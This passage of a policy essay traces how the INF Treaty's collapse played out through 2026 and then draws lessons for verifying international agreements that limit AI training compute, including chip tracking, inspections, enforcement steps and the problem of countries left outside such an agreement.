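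The shortage is the better explanation, because the United States has since agreed in principle to let Germany buy the same weapons. Merz announced the deal on 9 July, after a NATO summit in Ankara. Germany would buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers and station them on its own soil, according to *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (Defense News, 2026). The missiles could hit the same Russian targets as those under American command, though Moscow might mind them less under German command.

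The missile analyst Hoffmann wrote in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement* (2026) that the sale was still not formal in early October. Germany had set aside about €3.4 billion. Hoffmann estimates that three Typhon batteries would cost about €440 million and support about €1.2 billion. That would leave €1.76 billion, enough for some 440 missiles at €4 million each. Even if everything goes well, he expects the first missiles to arrive by 2030 and the last in late 2033. Internal German documents give 2031 as the date of the first delivery, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

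Tomahawk deliveries to Germany will be slow because many buyers want the missile. The United States had perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 Tomahawks when the Iran war began and has fired more than 1,000 since. Australia, Japan and the Netherlands are ahead of Germany in the queue. Germany is also working with France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and Britain on a European missile, but in May the German defence ministry would not promise one before 2030.

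### Russia's moratorium and its offers of checks

When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2019, Putin said Russia would not deploy new intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. In September he wrote to NATO members and other governments proposing that they join this non-binding moratorium. NATO refused because Russia already had several battalions of 9M729s. Moscow did not count these because it maintained that their range was under 500 km. The moratorium would therefore have kept American missiles out of Europe while leaving the Russian ones in place.

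Putin made a better offer in October 2020. Russia would keep the 9M729 out of its European territory if NATO deployed no such missiles in Europe, and each side could inspect the other. Russian inspectors would visit the Mk-41 sites, and NATO inspectors would look for the 9M729 at bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. These visits would have been more useful than the closed canister at Kubinka. But finding no 9M729s in Kaliningrad would not have shown whether there were any elsewhere in European Russia, or how far the missile could fly. NATO dismissed this offer too.

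The United States came closest to accepting such a swap in January 2022, while Russian troops were gathering around Ukraine. In a written reply to Russian demands, which the Spanish newspaper El País published, it offered to discuss a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland. In return, Russia would have to open two missile bases chosen by the United States. Choosing the bases would have dealt with part of the Kaliningrad problem. Washington had turned down a similar exchange in Geneva three years earlier, partly because the exchange would have equated a legal American launcher with a Russian violation. That objection probably mattered less with no treaty left to enforce. Russia invaded Ukraine within a month, and the idea went no further.

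On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik. It carried several warheads, none of them nuclear. The Pentagon said that Russia had based it on the RS-26, which analysts had suspected a decade earlier of being an intermediate-range weapon in disguise. Russia warned the United States about half an hour before the launch through the risk reduction centres that had once handled INF notifications. By February 2026 Russia had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine twice and announced its deployment in Belarus, which had also been a party to the treaty.

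The Russian foreign ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025, saying that the conditions for keeping it had disappeared because of American deployments in Europe and Asia. The Typhon in Luzon met the condition Putin had set in 2019, but only for Asia. The United States had no such missiles stationed in Germany when Russia lifted the limits everywhere.

The moratorium had not restrained Russia much. If Ukraine's count is right, Russia fired two 9M729s in 2022, while the moratorium was still in force. Given the range the missile has since shown, the moratorium should have covered it, though Moscow could say it never did. At most, the moratorium may have delayed the stationing of the Oreshnik outside Russia.

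### What the 9M729's use in Ukraine proves

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia was attacking Ukraine with the 9M729, the first confirmation that anyone had used it in combat. A second official said Russia had fired it 23 times since 21 August 2025 and twice in 2022, according to The Star's *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*. A Ukrainian law enforcement source later reported at least four launches on 17 February 2026, and others since October, according to The Jerusalem Post.

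The best-documented strike was on 5 October 2025, when a missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, near Lviv in western Ukraine, and killed five people. Ukrainian prosecutors say it had flown more than 1,200 km. That figure depends on Ukraine's own knowledge of the launch point, but it can be roughly checked. The village is over 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile launched from anywhere in Russia would have exceeded the treaty's 500 km limit. Belarus is closer, but nowhere in Belarus is 1,200 km from Lviv.

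The identification rests on debris. Ukrainian sources gave Reuters ten photographs of fragments from four western regions, some of them marked "9M729", and a reporter saw another marked piece in person. The missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis said that the images "really do appear to show the 9M729", and that the parts resembled those of related cruise missiles. Analysts at Janes also thought the fragments very likely came from a 9M729. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. Ukraine has an interest in the claim being believed, but an engine and airframe of the right design would be much harder to fake than a stamped label.

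In 2019, Russian officials said that the 9M729 carried the same fuel as the legal 9M728 and had a range of less than 480 km. The missile that hit Lapaiivka flew at least two and a half times as far. A cruise missile can save fuel by flying higher, but it is very unlikely to gain that much range, so Russia's 2019 description does not fit the missile it is firing now.

The combat record makes the American account much more probable, though the strike does not directly prove that Russia broke the treaty. The treaty had ended by 2025, and Russian engineers could in principle have fitted a larger fuel tank after August 2019 and kept the missile's name. That explanation is strained, and there is no sign that Moscow has offered it. It would mean that Russia spent years defending a missile that barely outranged anything it already had, let the treaty collapse over it, and then turned it into exactly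 the weapon the Americans had described.

Nobody outside the two governments can yet confirm what Russia flew before 2015, or from which launcher. The debris could, however, help show whether Russia possessed the banned missile while the treaty was in force. A component of a long-range 9M729 with a manufacturing date before August 2019 would be strong physical evidence that it did. The published descriptions mention a serial number, 0274, but no date. The two missiles fired in 2022 would be the best place to look for one.

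Analysts are less sure why Russia is using the missile. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, noted that it lets crews fire from safer places deep inside Russia. Lewis thought it gave Russia more missiles to draw on and more directions of attack, but he was surprised that Moscow would let Western experts study the fragments. William Alberque of the Pacific Forum, a think tank, saw its use as pressure on Ukraine during negotiations. The strikes of 2025 began less than a week after Trump and Putin met in Alaska.

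### China's missile force since 2018

China has expanded its force far more than either former party. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2024 allows a comparison with its estimates from 2018:

| Type of land-based missile | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter-range ballistic | 1,000–1,200 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 200–300 | 1,300 |
| DF-26 ballistic | 16–30 | 500 |
| Cruise | 200–300 | 400 |

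China's missile total rose from between 1,416 and 1,830 to about 3,100. The increase was in missiles that can fly more than 1,000 km, which rose from between 416 and 630 in 2018 to about 2,200 in 2024. These figures are estimates, and better counting may explain some of the increase, but not all of it. China's nuclear stockpile has also more than doubled, from about 280 warheads to more than 600.

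American missiles in Asia cannot have caused most of this buildup. The Pentagon had already counted about 1,800 of the longer-range missiles in its October 2023 report, six months before the first Typhon reached Luzon. Chinese planners may have been preparing for future American missiles, which the Pentagon had discussed openly since 2018. But China was already adding missiles while the treaty was in force, and the simplest explanation is that it continued.

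### What Shenzhen produced

The United States has tried several times to bring China into arms control. In June 2020 American negotiators invited China to talks with Russia in Vienna, and when China did not attend, they put Chinese flags in front of the empty seats. A Chinese official said the next month that Beijing would be happy to join if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's level. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended those talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

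Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired that February. In a joint declaration the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but set no date for it to start, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

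The three governments had already signed a statement containing the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, along with Britain and France, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promised dialogue would be new if it happens, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in contact. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, as quoted in The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

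Xi used the meeting to call for nuclear weapons to be banned and destroyed entirely, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026). Calling for abolition is easier for China than accepting a limit. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, and Beijing still gives this as its reason for refusing three-way reductions. A dialogue on nuclear risks also might not cover most of the missiles that the INF Treaty would have banned, because China's are mainly conventional, as are those the United States has sent to Asia.

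### How the predictions of 2018 and 2019 turned out

Supporters of withdrawal wanted land-based missiles in the western Pacific, and critics doubted that any ally would take them. Two allies eventually did, though it took almost five years and both describe the arrangement as temporary. The deployments are still far smaller than the dozens of launchers supporters imagined. A full battery carries 16 missiles, so it would take almost ten batteries to match the 154 Tomahawks that one submarine like the USS Michigan can carry. The army plans to field three more batteries by 2028.

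General Selva's argument that the United States could hit its targets without land-based missiles has held up well. In the Iran war, American ships fired large numbers of Tomahawks, and the supply of missiles ran short. Leaving the treaty gave the United States more places to fire from, which may matter a great deal in a war with China, but it did not provide more missiles, because Typhon uses the same Tomahawks as the navy.

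Peter Brookes of the Heritage Foundation did not expect an arms race with Russia, because he thought Russia could hardly afford one. Russia has since fielded a new ballistic missile and fired dozens of 9M729s during an expensive war, so its finances did not hold it back as he hoped. Still, there has not been much of an arms race in Europe, mainly because the United States has not competed.

Tong Zhao predicted that American missiles would lead China to build more weapons, including nuclear ones. China did build more, but mostly before the American missiles arrived, so its expansion is poor evidence for his explanation. Some supporters of withdrawal hoped that the missiles would push Beijing to spend more on defence and less on offensive weapons, but the Pentagon's figures show no sign of that.

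The critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, were most accurate about Europe, where they saw no obvious place for an American equivalent to the 9M729. Germany eventually agreed to host one, but the United States cancelled the deployment. The Trump administration's 2017 plan had relied on a competing American missile to get Russia to negotiate. The planned German deployment came closest to testing that idea, and press accounts of its cancellation do not mention any Russian concession in return.

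## What the case suggests about verifying agreements on AI

An agreement on AI would need to limit something that governments can count. Most proposals would set a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train one model, because developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Each government would want proof that the others were complying, since a country that held back while a rival secretly continued would fall behind.

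AI companies have the same problem with one another. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

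### Counting calculations and chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. Under their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need approval. Some models released by 2025 had already passed the higher limit. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

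The cap on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them running continuously would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 10,000 would take little more than a day. Anyone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need a large site, so inspectors could ignore the small ones.

Chips are also easier to track from the factory than missile launchers were. A government could have its own firms build a launcher in secret, but AI chips depend on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald,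 2026) describes checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, which the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. The paper suggests that these checks could also help to monitor an international agreement.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but found the buildings for only 15 percent. Intelligence agencies could presumably find many more, because Epoch looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. But satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings.

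### What researchers have taken from arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how governments had verified treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian limits on their own weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors had missed serious violations, such as Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Baker concluded that if governments prepared, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be about as difficult as tasks they had already managed. They would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a modest first system they could expand later.

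The INF Treaty fits awkwardly into that record. Baker counts its verification system among the strongest and its one alleged serious violation as detected, but inspections had ended about seven years before the first 9M729 test.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, better methods quickly reduce the computation needed, armies and spy agencies use AI for sensitive work, and treaties must cover that work too. Under those assumptions, governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. The forecast depends on equipment that nobody has yet used at scale and on governments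 choosing to pay for it.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, using Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. The short analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. In two-party treaties, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 percent of the time, while in treaties with more members an international institution did it almost half the time.

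Wan, Tefera and colleagues found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their sample goes back to 1817, long before satellites, so the 40 percent is better evidence of how often governments have gone without checks than of whether they could have had them.

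In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements on a 100-point scale. The INF Treaty came third with 53.74, behind two later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I and New START. The paper attributes the high scores to the danger of the weapons and also to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so small differences mean little.

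*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, is the most sceptical of these studies. Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a threshold. To check compliance, each side might ask how many chips the other had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers would also reveal how fast a rival could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Daley expects each government to restrict access for that reason, which would increase doubt about compliance, and opponents at home would then use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

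Two of the four lessons below come from Nelson, who was writing about the INF collapse in 2019, not about AI. They concern how long inspections should last and agreeing in advance how to respond to violations. The other two, on legal cover and secret evidence, are inferences from the 9M729 dispute, though Daley and Baker reach related conclusions from other treaties.

### A ban should not outlast its inspections

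The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. The analysis by Harack and colleagues implies that losing inspections while the ban continued would do more harm in an AI agreement. After 2001 the United States could still observe Russian missile flights. An outside observer can estimate a data centre's size and power supply, and so might know roughly how many chips it holds, but learns little about what those chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues accept that spies and hackers could find out more, but doubt that they could do so reliably for every data centre in a rival state.

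Baker offers the best reason to think that inspections mattered less for missiles. A country that wanted a new banned missile would have to test it at a banned range, so monitoring flight tests might be enough, and Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The 9M729 only partly supports this, because the United States says it watched the tests for about three years before it could tell that they were illegal. Longer inspections would probably not have caught the missile either.

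*Trust but Quantify* scores agreements on the number of checks, the depth of access, and four other features, but not on how long the checks last. The INF Treaty ranks third even though it had no inspections for 18 of its 31 years.

The weakness in the parallel is that an AI agreement could become outdated even while inspections continued. The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre range threshold meant the same thing in 2019 as in 1987. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would be 27 times lower after three years, and the 16 unmonitored chips that once needed two years to train a model of that level would need about four weeks.

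One draft agreement on AI lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The INF parties amended their inspection procedures but never had to redefine what the treaty banned. Redefining what is banned every year or two would give each side regular chances to reopen the agreement.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, to slow the fall, but that is harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors could keep new methods off the chips they monitor, including those in all the largest data centres, but could not stop people from developing and using such methods in small secret data centres.

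The lesson that inspections should last is sound, but an AI agreement would also need a way to change its limits, which Nelson has argued for in arms treaties generally.

### Permitted work can hide forbidden work

Russia hid the 9M729's long flights among legal tests of naval missiles. Daley does not discuss that case, but the difficulty of telling banned activity from permitted activity is also central to the article's argument. The same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A developer could also divide a large training run among several sites or companies, or describe it as something else.

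Exemptions would make verification harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body authorise larger training runs for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Permission would depend partly on how the developer meant to use the model, much as the INF Treaty allowed a long flight from a fixed launcher only if the missile was not meant for use on land.

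Detecting a violation late has worse consequences with software than with missiles. Russia had to build launch trucks and equip whole battalions before the 9M729 was much use, which gave the United States years to respond and something to count. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. The INF parties could watch each other crush missiles, but no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Daley therefore argues that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers an illegal run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

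Inspectors at a declared data centre could learn much more than a radar operator watching a missile. Under the draft treaty, a government would hand over the training code and give access to the data before any training run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work and check whether they got the same result.

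Harack and colleagues describe how to do some of this without revealing secrets. A computer would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The developer would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. If the data matched the string, the centre could test them against the rules and report only the result. INF inspectors had no comparable way to check the purpose of a test flight.

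Much of the verification technology is still at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware company that sells verification systems and so has an interest in their success, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot for repeating declared computations. Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres could often take their place. A country would then have to let a rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable commercial sites.

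Legal cover is therefore probably a smaller danger at declared data centres than it was on Russian test ranges, if both governments accept this much access. None of these tools can check undeclared data centres, and the INF inspectors had the same limitation.

### Secret evidence does not persuade allies

Washington never published its range data on the 9M729, and NATO took more than four years to accept the American finding. An accusation about a hidden data centre could be just as slow to win acceptance, because the accuser might withhold evidence to protect a spy or its access to a hacked network.

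Baker describes how nuclear inspectors deal with this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. An accusation based only on those tips would not be credible, so the agency investigates for itself. In Iran, other governments had told the agency about at least some of three suspected sites. Its inspectors took samples at all three and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, so the agency could report its own results.

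Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that neutral inspectors are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But their figures suggest that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably leave the checking to the two governments, as the INF Treaty did. Third countries would then have to decide which one to believe.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. Such records might help settle disputes, because an accused government could not easily call a record fabricated if it had helped set up the recording. The method does not cover undeclared sites, where an accuser would be most likely to rely on secret intelligence.

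Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust could review evidence that has to stay secret. The panel would protect the methods and release its conclusions, along with how uncertain they were. Daley proposed this for tests of whether a country could evade the monitoring, but a panel could assess accusations in the same way. In the 9M729 dispute, a panel might have confirmed to the Germans and the French that the long flights had taken place, without showing them how the United States knew.

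There is good reason to doubt the parallel with the INF Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for any agreement about what models can do, but less so for a compute threshold, because two laboratories can measure and compare numbers of chips or calculations.

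Politics also held the NATO allies back, and even without any public range data they eventually accepted the US finding that Russia had violated the treaty. Evidence they could check might have persuaded them earlier, perhaps before Russia deployed the missile, but it would not have removed their political reasons for delay.

### Agreed steps between accusation and exit

The INF Treaty provided for talks and a right to withdraw, but no agreed penalties short of withdrawal. Nelson argued that governments should define degrees of violation and agree on responses that take effect almost automatically once a joint body finds a violation. Her model was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which lifted sanctions could "snap back". For AI, Daley suggests responding with extra inspections or suspending access to the other side's markets, and agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious breach.

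An automatic response still needs someone to decide that a violation has happened. The INF commission had no voting procedure, so Russia could have blocked any finding against itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may have the same flaw. A council, initially of the United States and China, would approve special inspections of suspect sites, and its decisions generally need both members to agree. If that rule applied to these inspections, the accused government could block an inspection.

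Even where governments have such a right, they may not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that there has never been one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say governments are generally reluctant because violators have powerful protectors. They suggest letting unusual patterns in computing use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. But a sudden rise in a data centre's activity could have an innocent cause, and each unnecessary inspection would expose the secrets that Daley expects governments to protect.

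Regular meetings have a mixed record. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that START I's joint commission met several times a year and resolved disputes. The INF commission went at least 13 years without meeting. New START also had a commission, but Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year over Western support for Ukraine.

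Agreed steps seem to work when both governments want to keep the treaty. Escalating penalties might not have saved the INF Treaty, but they could have given Russia a stronger reason not to cheat in 2014, before it had any of the missiles in service.

An AI agreement would leave much less time to resolve a dispute over compliance. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would drop more than 700-fold in six years, about as long as the dispute over the 9M729 lasted. A developer could finish an illegal training run within months. The draft treaty lets its technical body order a pause in a monitored run that shows worrying results. The INF parties had no comparable measure, though a pause would work only at sites the inspectors knew about.

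Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel could become something like the communication centres that handled INF notifications, but neither government has to limit anything under these agreements.

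*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends more joint research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in August 2026, does not expect the next year or two of talks to produce a single arms control treaty. It notes that several Chinese ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI and none has clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models, while the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete. If one government accused the other of an illegal training run today, neither would have an office with clear authority to investigate it.

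## What the case suggests about states left outside an AI agreement

American officials complained that the INF Treaty restricted the United States and Russia while China remained free to build the missiles it banned. An AI agreement between the United States and China would put both in that position, bound by a limit that other countries could exceed. How soon this mattered would depend on which countries those were and how fast they could develop AI.

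### Who would be outside

The United States owns most of the world's AI computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the country has acquired 72 percent of the total since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent by performance but 18 percent by number of chips, because it depends on weaker ones. If the figures cover the same period, all other countries together have around 18 percent. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest sites, built or under construction in July 2026, are in China. The 60 or so sites together account for about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the count leaves out most of it.

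People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked three American models at the top of its index, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

States outside an American-Chinese agreement would therefore start far behind. Some, such as France, have companies that train large models, and others, such as the United Arab Emirates, have the money for large data centres. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, estimated in November 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a joint American and Chinese pause would last "a couple of years" if nobody enforced it on the rest of the world.

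Openly released models could shorten the time a state outside the agreement needs to develop advanced AI. Some developers publish a trained model for anyone to download and train further. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei were offering it to their customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit in the draft treaty, so an outsider with a copy would start from a model that the signatories could no longer legally train. The draft would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ calculations, but only its members would have to obey. The outsider could also be a company or a group of volunteers, since they can download a model too.

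If China were the outsider, the situation would look more like that of the INF Treaty. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to build AI infrastructure together and see a "narrow window to pull ahead". A Western agreement to limit AI would probably have much the same members as their coalition. China has a tenth of the world's computing power and would be free to exceed any limit those members set.

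An agreement to limit AI would make little sense without the United States, because its members would hold themselves back while the country that buys three quarters of the new computing power carried on. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, would have this problem if it tried to set limits without American membership.

### How soon an outsider could catch up

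A simple model with illustrative round numbers gives a rough estimate of how long an outsider would take to catch up. Suppose two signatories freeze the computing power they put into any one AI model, and the strongest outsider is at one eighth of their level, which is close to China's position against the United States in Epoch's figures (10 percent against 72). The catch-up time in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the outsider's yearly growth factor. If the outsider grows fourfold a year, it catches up in ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5 years. If the signatories deny it chips and its growth falls to twofold, it needs ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 years.

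| Outsider's yearly growth | What the rate stands for | Years to catch up from one eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Signatories deny it chips | 3.0 |
| 2.5-fold | Recent growth in chip sales | 2.3 |
| 3.3-fold | Growth in world capacity since 2022 | 1.7 |
| 4-fold | Outsider buys freely | 1.5 |
| 6-fold | Denied chips, but methods improve 3-fold | 1.2 |
| 12-fold | Buys freely, and methods improve 3-fold | 0.8 |

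The middle rates are based on actual growth. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match. A single determined country could expand its capacity faster than the world average for a while.

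The last two rows add the estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. These rows are probably too pessimistic, because much of the research on training methods happens in the United States and China and would slow down if both restricted it. But they show that denying chips to states outside the agreement does not address a good part of the problem.

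Most countries outside an American-Chinese agreement would start much further back than one eighth. From one sixty-fourth, a country growing fourfold a year would need three years to catch up, and one growing twofold a year would need six.

The model also treats catching up and overtaking as the same kind of work, but a developer that is behind can copy the leader. It can read published research or train its system on the answers of a better one, which Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly did. Partly because of such copying, Chinese developers were only about six months behind in late 2025 despite having far less computing power. An outsider might therefore catch up with a frozen leader sooner than the table suggests, then slow down because it would have nobody left to copy.

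These times are short compared with the schedule in the draft treaty, which sets the first review conference after three years and another every three years after that. By the first conference, an outsider growing fourfold a year would be at eight times the signatories' level, and one denied chips would just have drawn level. A useful review has to start early enough for governments to agree on a change before the outsider catches up. If they needed a year, the review would have to start six months after the agreement took effect for the faster outsider and two years after for the slower one. A year is optimistic, since the INF Treaty took six years from Reagan's first offer to its signing.

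The draft's 12-month notice period for withdrawal raises the same difficulty. A government that wanted to be out of the agreement by the time a fast outsider caught up would have to give notice six months in, when the outsider was still at a quarter of that government's level. A shorter notice period would ease this but also leave each signatory less sure of the other. The INF Treaty's six-month notice period caused no such problem, because China's missile force had taken two decades to grow.

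### How the 2025 draft treats non-members

Scher and colleagues try to solve the problem by making it very unattractive to stay out. Under their draft, only members could make AI chips, or own or operate large numbers of them. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but would by default refuse sales to non-members. They would also need permission from the agreement's technical body to sell non-members ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which include those in modern phones and laptops.

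A non-member could still rent AI chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors could check what it was doing. The paper mentions cutting off this access too, if necessary.

If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The drafters count four countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. They justify these measures because they think even one such failure with superintelligence could be as deadly as a large nuclear war.

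The draft's terms are less generous on decision-making power than on chips. Its executive council could add members only if the United States and China both agreed, and amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them. The remaining members could recommend changes and attend the review conferences, but would have no vote on the rules they had to follow.

The draft's withdrawal clause borrows the INF Treaty's wording about "extraordinary events", so a member could cite an outsider's progress as its reason for leaving. To discourage this, the draft would require a departing member to hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, or put them permanently out of use, and the member would remain exposed to military action.

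This might restrain a small country, but it is much less convincing against the United States or China, since neither is likely to surrender its data centres to the other. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the two governments could install switches to disable each other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. It leaves these stronger measures out of the draft.

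### Chips come from a few suppliers

The supply of chips is the strongest reason to expect a better outcome than in 2007. The INF parties had nothing comparable to withhold from other states. China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all developed their own missile programmes, some with foreign help, and no supplier could have stopped them all by refusing to sell one part. AI chips depend on a handful of companies, and Scher and colleagues say most of the processors probably come from only two or three of TSMC's plants. In the model, denying chips doubles the time an outsider needs.

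An American-Chinese agreement would, however, depend on countries outside it to withhold chips and the equipment to make them. TSMC is in Taiwan. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch, and two of the three firms that dominate the fast memory market are South Korean. Washington has a good deal of influence over all three governments, but it would have to persuade them to turn away customers to support an agreement they had not negotiated.

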